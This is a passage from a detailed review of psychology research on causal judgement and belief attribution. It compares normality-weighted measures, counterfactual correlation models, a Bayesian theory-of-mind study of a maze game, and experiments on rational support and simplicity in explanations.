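The normality of one cause also affects how people judge another. Kominsky and colleagues described a game in which Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a given number. He gets heads and rolls 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin if he had needed more than 11 rather than more than 2. When the rules let him win with either the coin or the dice, the required roll made no difference to judgements about the coin.

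Icard and colleagues made a further prediction, which nobody had tested, that people would prefer the more normal of two causes when either would have been enough. In one of their stories, a motion detector goes off when Suzy and Billy enter a room. The detector needs two people in some versions and one in others, and Billy is either supposed to be there or supposed to stay away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. One experiment used four stories about broken rules, with 426 participants after exclusions, and another used four about improbable events, with 370.

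| Average rating of the cause | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Improbable | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Probable | 4.58 | 4.67 |

People rated the abnormal cause higher when the outcome needed both causes and lower when either was enough. Blame does not easily explain this, because a person who breaks a rule is at least as blameworthy when their action alone is enough to produce the outcome. Other researchers attribute the effects of normality to what a speaker assumes a listener wants to know, but Icard and colleagues argue that existing accounts of this kind do not predict the reversal either.

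The pattern could help explain why one belief makes a better explanation than another. Sally would not have emptied the basket without believing both that her keys were lost and that they might be in it. If she is always losing her keys, the second belief is the unusual one, and people should prefer to cite it.

### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

Icard and colleagues explain all these effects with a weighted sum:

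causal strength = (1 − normality) × necessity + normality × sufficiency

The formula comes from Icard and Knobe's (2016) proposal about how people judge causes, in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*. In this proposal, people imagine alternatives to what happened, more readily those that are common or proper. When people imagine the cause absent, they keep the rest of the situation as it was and check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine the cause present, they let the background vary and check whether the outcome still occurs. The strength of the cause is the share of these checks it passes.

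If the outcome requires both causes, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency equal to the probability, or normality, of the other cause. When the other cause's normality is 0.5, a rare cause with a normality of 0.1 has a strength of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95, and a common one with a normality of 0.9 has a strength of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. If either cause is enough and both are present, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so each cause's strength equals its normality, which is 0.1 for the rare cause and 0.9 for the common one.

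The measure also gives the expected results for Alex's coin. When he needs both the coin and the dice to win, the coin scores 0.99 if the dice must total more than 2 and 0.51 if they must total more than 11. When either is enough, the coin scores 0.5 whichever total the dice must exceed.

Icard and colleagues compare their measure with several older ones. The plainest is the difference a cause makes to the probability of the outcome:

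P(A | do(C)) − P(A | do(not C))

With two independent causes, this difference equals the other cause's probability when the outcome needs both, and one minus that probability when either is enough. It does not depend on how normal the cause itself is, so it cannot explain why people rate the same cause higher or lower as it becomes more unusual. But Icard and colleagues note that many older measures had a different purpose, such as describing what causal strength really is, whereas theirs is meant to describe how people judge it.

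### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, also think that people imagine alternatives. In their model, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across them, without separately checking for necessity and sufficiency. Quillien and Lucas suggest that this serves to pick out causes that would bring about the outcome in other situations too. Oxygen is a poor candidate for the cause of a fire because it is so often present without one.

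The imagined alternatives stay close to what happened. For each background factor, a person keeps the actual value with probability s and otherwise draws a new one according to how probable the values are. A value of s = 0.73 best fit Quillien and Lucas's new data. With that value, if a player draws a green ball from a box where one ball in ten is green, the ball is also green in about 76 percent of the imagined alternatives (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1).

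For a cause and an outcome that either occur or do not, and that no third factor influences,

correlation = [P(A | do(C)) − P(A | do(not C))] × √{P(C)[1 − P(C)] / (P(A)[1 − P(A)])}

All the probabilities refer to the imagined alternatives. The first part is the plain difference, and the second accounts for how much the cause and the outcome vary. When a third factor influences both the cause and the outcome, the full model uses the average effect of intervening on the cause instead of the simple correlation. Ann's boots would therefore still score zero as a cause of her taking the umbrella.

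Icard's measure and the correlation model usually make the same predictions when there are only two causes, and both fitted earlier experiments well. Quillien and Lucas therefore designed games of chance with more causes. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain one coloured ball in ten and two contain nine in ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win. Icard's measure then reduces to normality times sufficiency, which is higher for the probable draws. The correlation model gives higher scores to the improbable draws, because winning usually depends on them. Even if people ignored what happened and imagined rounds purely by their probability, the correlation with winning would be 0.62 for an improbable draw and 0.13 for a probable one. The 37 participants rated the improbable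 draws higher, at 6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

Another game had three urns, in which 5, 50 and 95 percent of the balls were coloured, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. When all three balls drawn were coloured, people rated the draw from the 50 percent urn highest, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the improbable draw and 5.12 for the probable one. The correlation model predicts this because in many alternatives the improbable draw fails and the probable one succeeds, so the draw from the 50 percent urn decides the game. Icard's measure favours the probable draw, which people rated lowest. When the probable draw failed and the player won with the other two, people rated the improbable draw higher, at 7.65 against 6.36 for the draw from the 50 percent urn. Across both versions, the average ratings correlated at 0.99 with the correlation model and 0.67 with Icard's measure,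 although there were only five averages to predict.

The evidence is mixed. In a third game, the player needed a ball of each of two colours, and one of the colours was available from two urns. Both models ranked the draws correctly within each version of the game, but Icard's did better across versions, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. A fourth experiment used a kind of pinball in which a top flipper sends the ball left or right, and the flipper on that side sends it into a bucket or off the screen. People were much more inclined to say that the player won because of the top flipper when the flipper on the other side, which the ball never reached, pointed away from its bucket (an average rating of 7.11, against 4.95 when it pointed towards the bucket). Here the correlation model did better, at 0.91 against 0.81. On balance the results favour the correlation model, but Quillien and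 Lucas think the third game is a reason to try improving Icard's.

The same experiments bear on the choice between hypothetical and counterfactual interventions. If people judged causes by imagining the game from scratch, s would be zero. That version of the correlation model predicted the ratings poorly in the last three games, with correlations of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.08, so people's judgments clearly depend on what actually happened. Ying and colleagues' hypothetical interventions may work well enough for their game, but they would be a poor general account of how people judge causes.

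A single number for closeness to the actual world describes people's judgements but does not explain how they make them. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested two models of this process. Both assume that people start from what happened and change the imagined situation in a limited number of random steps, so it stays close to the actual one. People step between whole situations in the Counterfactual Mutation Sampler, and between possible states of the hidden background factors in the Exogenous Sampler.

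Rehder and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice and then asked each student 56 questions about causes and alternatives. The Exogenous Sampler fitted the answers as well as the existing scheme that Quillien and Lucas use, with average correlations of 0.675 and 0.676. The Counterfactual Mutation Sampler reached 0.61. A model that left out what actually happened reached 0.57, though it was the best model for about a fifth of the students. The two leading models matched the students' average ratings of causes closely, at about 0.95, but matched individual students' ratings less well, at 0.73.

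The Exogenous Sampler's advantage is that it also predicts response times and the effect of time pressure, among other things that the experiment did not test. The study also does not settle the dispute with Icard, because all four models used correlation to judge causes.

### A formula for beliefs

Most of these experiments concern pens, dice and urns. Ying and colleagues apply similar ideas to beliefs, in order to predict which ones people attribute to a player searching for a key. Their formula is

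causal relevance = [(1 − normality) × necessity]^α × [normality × sufficiency]^β

They compute all three quantities at the point where the player's beliefs last changed, which is when she last opened a box. Normality is the probability that she would hold the belief at that point, given what had happened before. Necessity is the probability that she would not have made her later moves if an intervention had made the belief statement false. Sufficiency is the probability that she would have made those moves if an intervention had made the statement true.

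Ying and colleagues chose the exponents that best matched people's rankings. When causal relevance was the only criterion in the model, the exponent on necessity (α) was 1.6 and the exponent on sufficiency (β) was 10, the highest value they tried. With these values, halving a belief's necessity cuts its score to about a third, while halving its sufficiency cuts it to about a thousandth. When they added accuracy to the model, α was 1.5 and β was 3.1.

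Ying and colleagues say that they follow Icard's measure, but they multiply its two terms, whereas Icard and colleagues add them. Multiplying makes the score zero whenever either term is zero, even if the other is high. For example, if the player has just seen that box 2 is empty, her belief that it is empty has a normality of 1, which makes one term zero. The belief then scores zero even if she would have gone elsewhere without it. Ying and colleagues want this result because such beliefs make poor explanations. Icard's sum would give the belief a score equal to its sufficiency.

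Multiplying also fails to reproduce the finding Icard and colleagues set out to explain, that people prefer the unusual cause when the outcome needs both causes and the usual cause when it needs only one. In their examples, a cause's own normality does not affect its necessity or sufficiency, so it enters the product only through (1 − normality)^α × normality^β. This factor is the same in both situations, so no choice of exponents can reproduce the finding. With exponents of 1, otherwise identical causes with normalities of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same score. With the fitted exponents of 1.6 and 10, the score is highest at a normality of about 0.86 in both situations.

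A small calculation shows another difference. Suppose half of all players in a certain position would think that the key is in box 1. A player walks to box 1 with probability 0.9 if they have this belief and 0.1 if they don't, so necessity and sufficiency are both 0.9. With exponents of 1, the belief scores (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.9), or 0.20. The table compares it with two beliefs that have no effect, since players walk to box 1 with probability 0.5 whether or not they hold them. The correlation is calculated on the assumption that how often people imagine an alternative depends only on its probability.

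| Belief | Normality | Necessity | Sufficiency | Product | Icard's sum | Plain difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the key is in box 1 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She knows who George Washington was | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| She thinks it will rain tomorrow | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the product nor the sum gives the irrelevant beliefs a score of zero. If an action has probability p whether or not someone holds a belief, the belief's sufficiency is p and its necessity is 1 − p. Both are above zero unless the action is certain or impossible. Under the product, the belief about rain also scores five times as high as the knowledge of Washington, although neither has anything to do with the walk.

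This score can rank beliefs in the wrong order. Suppose a sign now points to box 1, so that 98 percent of players think the key is there, and the belief affects the walk as strongly as before. The walk now has a probability of 0.88, and the score for the belief about the key falls to 0.016. The irrelevant belief about rain scores 0.026, so it ranks higher. The plain difference is still 0.8 for the belief about the key and zero for the belief about rain, and the correlations are 0.35 and zero.

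The formula avoids this mistake with the fitted exponents, α = 1.6 and β = 10. It penalises low sufficiency so heavily that the belief about the key ranks above the irrelevant ones with or without the sign. The formula may therefore predict people's rankings well in the game, where Ying and colleagues chose statements that were all plausible. But its scores do not measure how much difference a belief made. With these exponents and no sign, the knowledge of Washington scores about 15 times as high as the belief about rain, reversing their order in the table.

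The best measure depends on what it is for. The plain difference is the natural way to find out whether a belief mattered at all, but it gives no reason to prefer an unusual cause to a usual one. Icard's sum was designed to grade factors already known to be causes, since the stories in the experiments stated what the outcome depended on. It should not be used to decide whether something is a cause. Of the measures in the table, only the correlation both gives irrelevant beliefs a score of zero and takes normality into account. It is therefore promising for beliefs, although the evidence for it comes from cases involving games of chance and hormones. Ying and colleagues leave a comparison of the two approaches to future work.

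Even the correlation cannot replace a test for actual causes. If Ruth's two motives are equally common and either would be enough to make her visit, each correlates with the visit at 0.58 across imagined alternatives sampled according to their probability. The figure is the same whether both motives led her to visit or kindness was only a backup. Quillien and Lucas accept this kind of limit, and suggest that people do not consider a pre-empted factor when they grade causes because they have already judged that it had no influence. In Ruth's case, people would decide that she did not act out of kindness before asking how strong a cause her hope of a legacy was.

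## Which criterion best predicts the beliefs people attribute?

To test which criterion people follow, Ying and colleagues asked people which beliefs they would attribute to the player in the treasure game, then compared the answers with scores for accuracy, informativity and causal relevance. Causal relevance was the best single predictor by a wide margin, though it is less clear whether people were responding to causes.

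### The ranking task

The 41 participants, recruited online in the United States, watched animations of a player crossing a maze to reach a treasure chest. Each key opens one door of the same colour, and some keys are visible while others are hidden in boxes. Ying and colleagues built 18 scenarios from six mazes, with three arrangements of keys and routes for each, although they write at one point that participants completed 21. In many scenarios the player has a false belief, opens an empty box and changes her plan.

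After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs. Some statements combined two claims, such as that there is a red key in box 1 and a blue key in box 2. Others were more emphatic ("there must be a red key in box 1") or used "knows" instead of "believes". Ying and colleagues made all three statements plausible because they expected people to prefer true statements to false ones regardless of other criteria.

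Participants ranked the descriptions by "which description you would most likely give to describe the player's belief". They were not asked for an explanation or told of a listener, so any preference for explanatory beliefs would be their own. However, they were told to think about what felt natural to say on seeing the player's actions, which may have encouraged them to look for the beliefs behind those actions.

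### From moves to scores

Scoring the statements requires a model of how beliefs lead to moves and a way to decide whether a sentence is true of a given state of mind. Both come from earlier work by the same group. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), the player always knew where the keys were, and an observer had to work out what she knew. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) added uncertain and false beliefs.

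The model lists every way of placing up to two keys in the boxes that leaves the chest within reach. It represents a player's state of mind by dividing three equal weights among these arrangements. For example, a single blue key in one of three boxes gives three arrangements and ten possible states of mind. In three of them the player is certain of one box, in six she thinks one box twice as likely as another, and in one she gives each box a third. When she opens a box, the weight on any arrangement she can now see is false drops to zero.

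For each possible move, the model estimates the cost of reaching the chest, averaged over the arrangements the player considers possible. The probability of a move falls exponentially as this cost rises:

P(move | beliefs) ∝ exp(−estimated cost)

An observer can then use Bayes's rule to work backwards from her moves to her beliefs.

The next step is to translate each statement into logic. "The player believes there is a blue key in box 1" becomes the claim that she gives this a probability of at least 0.75. "Might" requires only 0.20, and "must" requires 0.95. The group chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings in the earlier experiment. With only three weights, the only probability above 0.75 is 1. The model therefore cannot distinguish believing that there is a key in box 1 from believing that there must be one, or predict a preference between the two statements.

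The model then scores each statement for accuracy, informativity and causal relevance, using the formulas from earlier sections. It combines the scores in a weighted sum of logarithms, and the chance that a statement is ranked first grows exponentially with this sum. The model applies the same rule to the remaining two statements to choose second place. Averaging over all six possible orders gives a predicted average rank for each statement, which Ying and colleagues compared with the average rank people gave it.

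### Results

| Criteria in the model | Correlation with people's rankings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Informativity | 0.43 | 0.36–0.48 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Informativity and causal relevance | 0.81 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Accuracy and causal relevance | 0.82 | 0.77–0.84 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.77–0.84 |

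Ying and colleagues split the participants in half, and the two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.94. People therefore largely agreed, and even the best model did not capture everything they agreed on.

Accuracy and informativity predict attributed beliefs much better together than separately, because accuracy alone favours cautious statements and informativity alone favours bold ones. Together they reach a correlation of 0.68, but causal relevance alone reaches 0.81, and adding the other two raises this only to 0.82. In the model with all three criteria, the best weight for informativity was close to zero.

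The results for informativity also depend on whether the imagined listener can see the maze. The figures in the table are for a listener who can. For one who cannot, informativity alone correlates at 0.35 with people's rankings, and accuracy and informativity together correlate at 0.54. One possible reason is that even the belief that an open box is empty would be informative to such a listener, although people watching the game would be unlikely to mention it.

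### Scenarios where the models disagree

The causal model and the combined accuracy and informativity model usually rank the same statement first, and people usually ranked it first too. The models' rankings differ more for the other two statements, which people were also less certain about.

In scenario B, the player picks up a red key and walks away from a blue one. She needs a blue key to reach the chest, so she is probably looking for another blue key in the two boxes. The combined model ranks statement 3 above statement 1 in this scenario, and statement 1 above statement 3 in scenario C, because in each case the higher-ranked statement is more informative, although it is less accurate. People and the causal model rank the more accurate statement higher in both scenarios.

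Ying and colleagues conclude that the combined model has difficulty weighing high accuracy against high informativity. That seems right, but these two cases are weak evidence for causal relevance in particular. In both, accuracy alone would have ranked the two statements as people did. A lower weight on informativity might have done so too, though perhaps with errors in other cases.

Both models fail in scenario D. The player walks to box 3, although box 2 is closer both to her and to the chest. Statement 2 is that she believes the red key is in box 2 or box 3. People ranked this statement higher than the models did. The combined model ranks it last because it is less informative than statement 1. The causal model gives it a low score because a rational player with that belief would have checked box 2 first, which makes her actual walk unlikely.

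Ying and colleagues suggest that the player may not be as rational as the model assumes. Alternatively, people may take the statement to mean either that she thinks the key is in box 2 or that she thinks it is in box 3. Participants may also have been explaining only why she was heading for those boxes at all, whereas the causal score concerns her exact sequence of moves. The belief explains the general direction well, even if it doesn't explain why she chose the farther box.

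### Did accuracy get a fair test?

Accuracy may matter more when people choose what to say than a correlation of 0.36 suggests. If every statement on offer is plausible, accuracy cannot vary much, so it cannot predict much.

The same kind of score did better in earlier experiments, which used a wider range of statements. In *Understanding Epistemic Language*, each scenario had three plausible statements and two implausible ones, and participants rated how likely each was to be true. Their ratings correlated at 0.76 with the model's scores, or 0.81 when the researchers supplied correct translations into logic. In the simpler game of *Grounding Language about Belief*, with 100 participants, the correlation was 0.92. These correlations may also be higher than 0.36 because participants were judging whether statements were true rather than choosing what to say.

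Another problem is that the accuracy score gives every statement an initial probability of 50%, so it is not the probability that the statement is true. Ying and colleagues made this correction because it had worked in the earlier experiments, where people rated "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" little higher for being true in more possible situations than "there is a red key in box 1". The correlation in *Grounding Language about Belief* was 0.92 with the correction, compared with 0.86 when every arrangement of keys was initially equally likely.

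The later experiment supports the correction less strongly. The correction raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 for statements about what the player believed at the start of the game, but made almost no difference for statements about what she believed at the moment of rating (0.81 with it and 0.82 without). The ranking experiment used statements about what she believed at the moment of rating, but Ying and colleagues report no result for accuracy in the ordinary sense, which is the probability of the statement given the moves and realistic starting probabilities.

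The treatment of "knows" may also have affected the scores. The model counts any true belief as knowledge, but people seem to require more. In one scenario from the earlier work, the player walked confidently past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3. Before she opened it, people thought she probably didn't know which box contained the red key, presumably because she hadn't looked. The model put the probability that she didn't know below one half. This kind of error would distort the scores for all three criteria, because they use the same translation.

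### How causal is the causal score?

The omission of ordinary accuracy matters because one of the two terms in the causal score, normality times sufficiency, is very like it. Normality is how probable the player's belief was before the moves, and sufficiency is how probable the moves would be if someone gave her the belief. If giving her the belief has the same effect on her moves as learning that she has it, the product is simply a joint probability:

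normality × sufficiency = P(she has the belief and makes these moves)

Dividing this by the overall probability of the moves gives the probability of the belief given the moves, which is accuracy in the ordinary sense. The divisor is the same for all three statements in a scenario, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The fitted score weights this term far more heavily than the other, with an exponent of 10 against 1.6.

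Under the same assumption, the other term, (1 − normality) × necessity, is the probability that the player lacks the belief and makes different moves. Like informativity, it penalises beliefs that every player in her position would have.

Necessity may contribute little to the prediction when a walk is long. Suppose players with a certain belief make the observed move with probability 0.8 at each of six steps, and players without it do so with probability 0.5. The probability of the whole walk is 0.26 with the belief and 0.016 without it, so the belief has a necessity of 0.98. If half of all players have this belief, the walk's overall probability is 0.14, and even an irrelevant belief has a necessity of 0.86. Almost any exact sequence of moves would probably not occur again if the day were replayed from the same point, whichever belief was removed.

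We can compare the scores using the example of a single blue key in one of three boxes. Suppose all ten states of mind are equally common, and players walk to each box with the probability they assign to the key being there. A player walks to box 1.

| She thinks the key … | States of mind in which this is true | Chance of the walk if true | Chance if false | Accuracy from an even start | Ordinary accuracy | Information gain (bits) |
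|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in box 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| is in box 1 or box 2 | 4 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| might be in box 1 | 6 in 10 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.7 |

With the fitted weights of 10 for accuracy and 6 for informativity, the combined model ranks "is in box 1" first, although this belief is only 30 percent probable. The causal model, with its own fitted weights, ranks the beliefs in the same order as ordinary accuracy, with "might be in box 1" first and "is in box 1" last. The two models' rankings differ here much as they do in scenarios B and C, but the beliefs in this example need no causal analysis beyond the probabilities in the table.

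The argument assumes that setting a belief and learning of it have the same effect on the predicted moves. The effects differ when something else influences both the belief and the action, as the forecast influenced both Ann's boots and her umbrella. In the game, the player's beliefs are the only part of her mind that varies, and the model uses her earlier moves in either case. The assumption then holds if, after an intervention, the model fills in the rest of her beliefs as an observer would after learning that the statement was true. A statement such as "she thinks the key might be in box 1" is compatible with many states of mind, so the model needs a rule for choosing among them, and this is the simplest one.

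If the assumption holds, the experiment could not have shown whether people distinguish beliefs that cause an action from beliefs that merely accompany it. Ordinary accuracy and informativity together might have predicted the rankings about as well as the causal score did.

### What the correlations support

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios do not clearly separate causal relevance from the combination of accuracy and informativity. The causal model's rankings correlate at 0.81 with those of the model that combines accuracy and informativity, as strongly as they correlate with people's rankings. Ying and colleagues suggest that good causal explanations also tend to be accurate and informative, but that accurate and informative explanations are less reliably good causal ones.

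Partial correlations can be calculated from the published correlations. Holding the causal model's predictions constant reduces the combined model's correlation with people's rankings from 0.68 to 0.07. The causal model's correlation is still 0.60 when the combined model's predictions are held constant. The causal model therefore accounts for something in people's rankings that the combined model misses, but the combined model adds almost nothing to the causal one. The causal model's advantage could come from causal relevance, or from ordinary accuracy together with a better penalty for stating the obvious.

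The correlations may also overstate how well the criteria would predict answers in new scenarios, because Ying and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest correlation with the same averages they were predicting. The three average ranks in a scenario always add up to 6, so 18 scenarios supply only 36 independent numbers. Causal relevance is called a single factor, but it combines three quantities and has two fitted weights. That gives it an advantage over accuracy alone or informativity alone, but not over the two together, which also have two weights. A causal score without normality would show how much necessity and sufficiency contribute by themselves, but Ying and colleagues don't report one.

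The experiment still supports the conclusion that people favour beliefs that the player probably had, that would have led to her moves, and that were not already obvious. Neither the strength of the evidence for a plausible belief nor how much it would tell a listener explains their choices on its own. Causal relevance is a natural description of this preference, but the data do not establish that people choose a belief by imagining what would have happened without it.

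### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later test concerns the words people use to describe one person's influence on another. In *Causal language about social interactions*, Teo, Bergey and Gerstenberg showed 300 people animations of a farmer who wants a prize, such as fruit or gold, and a wizard who may interfere. The wizard could move a rock, put up a true or false signpost, or add fruit to a basket. Participants chose whether the wizard had "caused", "enabled" or "allowed" the outcome, or "made no difference" to it.

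Teo and colleagues' model estimates whether the outcome would have been different if the wizard had acted otherwise, infers what the farmer wanted, and favours the expression that is most informative to a listener. They fitted the model on some scenarios and tested it on the rest. The average prediction error was 0.95 for the full model, 1.22 without the causal part, 1.10 without the farmer's preferences and 1.23 without informativity.

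Informativity therefore mattered here, although it added almost nothing to causal relevance in the treasure game. The available answers may explain the difference. In Teo and colleagues' model, anything the wizard "enabled" he also "caused", so several expressions can be true of the same scene, and informativity helps to choose among them. The model predicted "allowed" too often when the farmer already knew where the gold was and the wizard did nothing, because its causal measure counted the false signpost that the wizard could have put up. People often said that the wizard had made no difference in these cases.

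Two other projects have made such models easier to build. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, point out that each existing probabilistic model describes a particular agent doing a particular task. A model of someone in a maze, for instance, includes the fact that walls are solid, which isn't part of a theory of mind. They propose a programming language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which researchers can write a model for any social situation. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, use an AI model to write the description of the game and the player from instructions and pictures. Neither project tests which explanations people choose, but both could help researchers test this beyond a single game.

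### Separating the criteria

A better test needs beliefs that correlate with an action without causing it. Suppose half of all players have read a note saying that box 1 holds a blue key and box 3 holds a red key. This maze has no red doors, so the red key is useless. Players who read the note believe both claims and walk to box 1 with probability 0.9. The others believe neither and walk there with probability 0.3.

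An observer who sees a player walk to box 1 should give each belief a probability of 75 percent (0.45/0.60). Each statement would give one bit of information to a listener who knows about the notes but not who has read them. Accuracy and informativity therefore cannot distinguish the two beliefs, with or without the even start. But removing only the belief about the blue key would lower a reader's chance of walking to box 1 from 0.9 to 0.3, while removing only the belief about the red key would leave it at 0.9. With the fitted exponents, the causal score is about 140 times as high for the belief about the blue key as for the belief about the red key.

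Most people would surely mention the blue key. To measure how much causal relevance matters, the experimenter could give the other belief an advantage, for example by letting participants watch the player look into box 3 and see the red key there. The belief about the red key would then be certain, but still news to a listener who had not been watching. The experimenter could also make the note less reliable, so that the belief about the blue key became less probable, and record when people stopped choosing it. That would show how much accuracy people would give up for causal relevance.

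## Do people also want behaviour to make sense and explanations to be simple?

An explanation can be accurate, informative and causally relevant without making the action look sensible, and none of these three criteria favours short explanations. Jern and colleagues proposed that people also prefer explanations that provide rational support and cite few factors. An explanation provides rational support if the beliefs and desires it cites make the action a sensible choice for the agent. As an example of citing too many factors, they consider it worse to say that a speeding driver was late, didn't know the limit and had a broken speedometer than to give just one of these reasons, because any one would have been enough.

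### Choosing a seat

Jern and colleagues tested the two principles with a story about a meeting. Alice, Bob and Carol are sitting in a row of chairs when Lori arrives and takes one of the free seats. In one version she sits near Alice, in another midway between Alice and Bob, and in a third near Bob. Participants saw a diagram of the row and rated 13 explanations of her choice from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Each explanation named the people she wanted to sit near or far from, such as "near Alice and far from Carol".

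The measure of rational support is the probability that someone with only those wishes would take that seat. Sitting d places from someone Lori likes is worth e^(−kd) to her, and sitting d places from someone she wants to avoid is worth 1 − e^(−kd), where k sets how quickly the value changes with distance. She adds up these values for each seat and chooses each seat with probability proportional to its total. In this story, simplicity depends only on how many people the explanation mentions. Jern and colleagues expected people to combine the two by Bayes's rule, with simplicity as the prior and rational support as the likelihood.

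The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. In the first experiment each person saw one version of the story, and in the repeat each person saw all three.

| Model | First experiment (105 people) | Repeat (85 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity alone | 0.004 | −0.06 |
| Rational support alone | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.48 | 0.42 |
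| Product of the two, not normalised | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Simplicity alone could not predict people's ratings, because it gives "near Alice" and "far from Alice" the same score. When Lori sat near Alice, people rated these the best and the worst of the 13 explanations. More surprisingly, adding simplicity by Bayes's rule made the predictions worse. The most successful model multiplies the same two quantities but does not turn the results into probabilities. Jern and colleagues suggest that people consider how well the seat served Lori's wishes and ignore how well other seats would have.

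Suppose five seats are free, all between Alice and Bob, and Lori takes the one next to Alice. With k at 0.25, the value that best fitted the most successful model, the seat is worth 0.78 to her if she only wants to be near Alice, and she would choose it with probability 0.31. If she wants to be near both Alice and Bob, the seat is worth more, at 1.07, but the other four are worth almost as much, so the probability falls to 0.21. People rated the explanation "near Alice and near Bob" much higher than the Bayesian model predicted, both when Lori sat next to Alice and when she sat midway between the two. They apparently did not mind that other seats would have satisfied these wishes nearly as well.

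The better model both adds simplicity and drops the normalisation, so the rise from 0.73 to 0.87 does not show how much simplicity matters by itself. Jern and colleagues do not report a model that only drops the normalisation. Comparing pairs of explanations tests simplicity more directly. When Lori sat near Alice, people rated "near Alice" higher than "near Alice and far from Bob and Carol", by 1.00 point in the first experiment and 0.64 in the repeat, although her seat was the best choice under both explanations. When she sat near Bob, "near Bob" was rated higher than "far from Alice and Carol", by 1.27 points in the first experiment and 1.49 in the repeat. However, a second analysis, which treated the ratings as ordered categories rather than measurements, did not support the first difference in either experiment and strongly supported the second only in the repeat. The evidence for simplicity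 is therefore much weaker than the evidence for rational support.

Participants might also have preferred an explanation that was not on the list. To check, Jern and colleagues asked 45 other people to write their own explanations, and 39 of them gave one of the 13 on the list.

Counting the factors in an explanation is only one way to measure its simplicity. If Lori and Alice belong to one team and Carol to a rival team, a single fact explains both of Lori's wishes. Jern and colleagues cite an experiment by Pacer and Lombrozo in which people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms with two diseases that had a common origin rather than two unrelated diseases, even though the first explanation involves more causes in total. The seating stories could not test this preference because they gave no reasons for Lori's wishes.

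### Where will the clown be?

In another experiment, 100 participants read about people choosing seats for a show with a clown, an acrobat and a magician on three separate stages. Each person in the story either liked or disliked clowns and was indifferent to the other performers. The 13 explanations of a person's choice differed in what the person believed, ranging from not knowing where anyone would perform to having a belief about all three stages.

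Rational support alone now gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.92 when the person liked clowns and 0.86 when the person disliked them. The Bayesian combination reached 0.78 and 0.66, the product 0.69 and 0.62, and simplicity alone was close to zero. An overview early in the paper states the opposite, but the results are clear. People did not prefer the shorter explanations, even though the magician's location could not matter to someone who cared only about clowns. A follow-up with different stories had a similar result.

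Jern and colleagues offer two possible reasons why simplicity mattered for likes and dislikes but not for beliefs. People who hear only that Jacob believed the clown would be on stage A may infer that he had no idea about the other stages, since the speaker would otherwise have mentioned them. The short explanation then describes his view of all three stages, as the long one does. Hearing that Lori likes Alice, by contrast, implies nothing about her opinion of Bob. Alternatively, people may assume ignorance unless they hear otherwise. Either way, leaving out simplicity probably did little harm to Ying and colleagues' models, because the statements in the treasure game were all about beliefs.

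### Support without influence

Rational support, the probability of the choice given the attitude, is closely related to causal sufficiency, in which an intervention puts the attitude in place. The two are equal when nothing else influences both the attitude and the choice. Jern and colleagues, whose models meet this condition, write that identifying sufficient causes of behaviour means identifying causes with perfect rational support. But rational support doesn't test whether the attitude was necessary, because it doesn't compare the choice with what the person would have done without the attitude.

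Suppose the organiser of Lori's meeting has put name cards on the chairs, and Lori's card happens to be next to Alice. Lori would like to sit near Alice, but she always sits where her card is. Then

P(she takes the seat | do(she wants to be near Alice)) = 1

P(she takes the seat | do(she does not want to be near Alice)) = 1

Her wish to sit near Alice makes this the best seat in the room, so it gives the choice full rational support. The wish is also sufficient, because she takes the seat whenever she has the wish. But its necessity is zero, because she would take the same seat without it, so the wish makes no difference to where she sits. Someone who had not noticed the cards would probably still think "she wanted to sit near Alice" an excellent explanation.

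The measure cannot detect idle wishes because it is based on how likely someone would be to choose the seat if they acted only on the cited wish. This assumes that Lori acted on the wish, which is what Davidson's challenge calls into question.

People can tell whether a desire caused an outcome when a story makes this plain. Korman (2017), in *Puzzles of Human Behavior*, describes a story from research by Feinfield and colleagues. A boy wants to go to the park, but his mother wants him to go to school, so he sets off for school to please her. He takes a wrong turn and ends up at the park, but not because he wanted to go there. Three-year-olds struggle with such stories, and children of four or five begin to understand them. The seating experiments did not separate rational support from influence in this way. Any wish that made sense of where Lori sat could also have led her to sit there,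 so high ratings for rational support may partly reflect a belief that the wish was the cause.

### Influence without support

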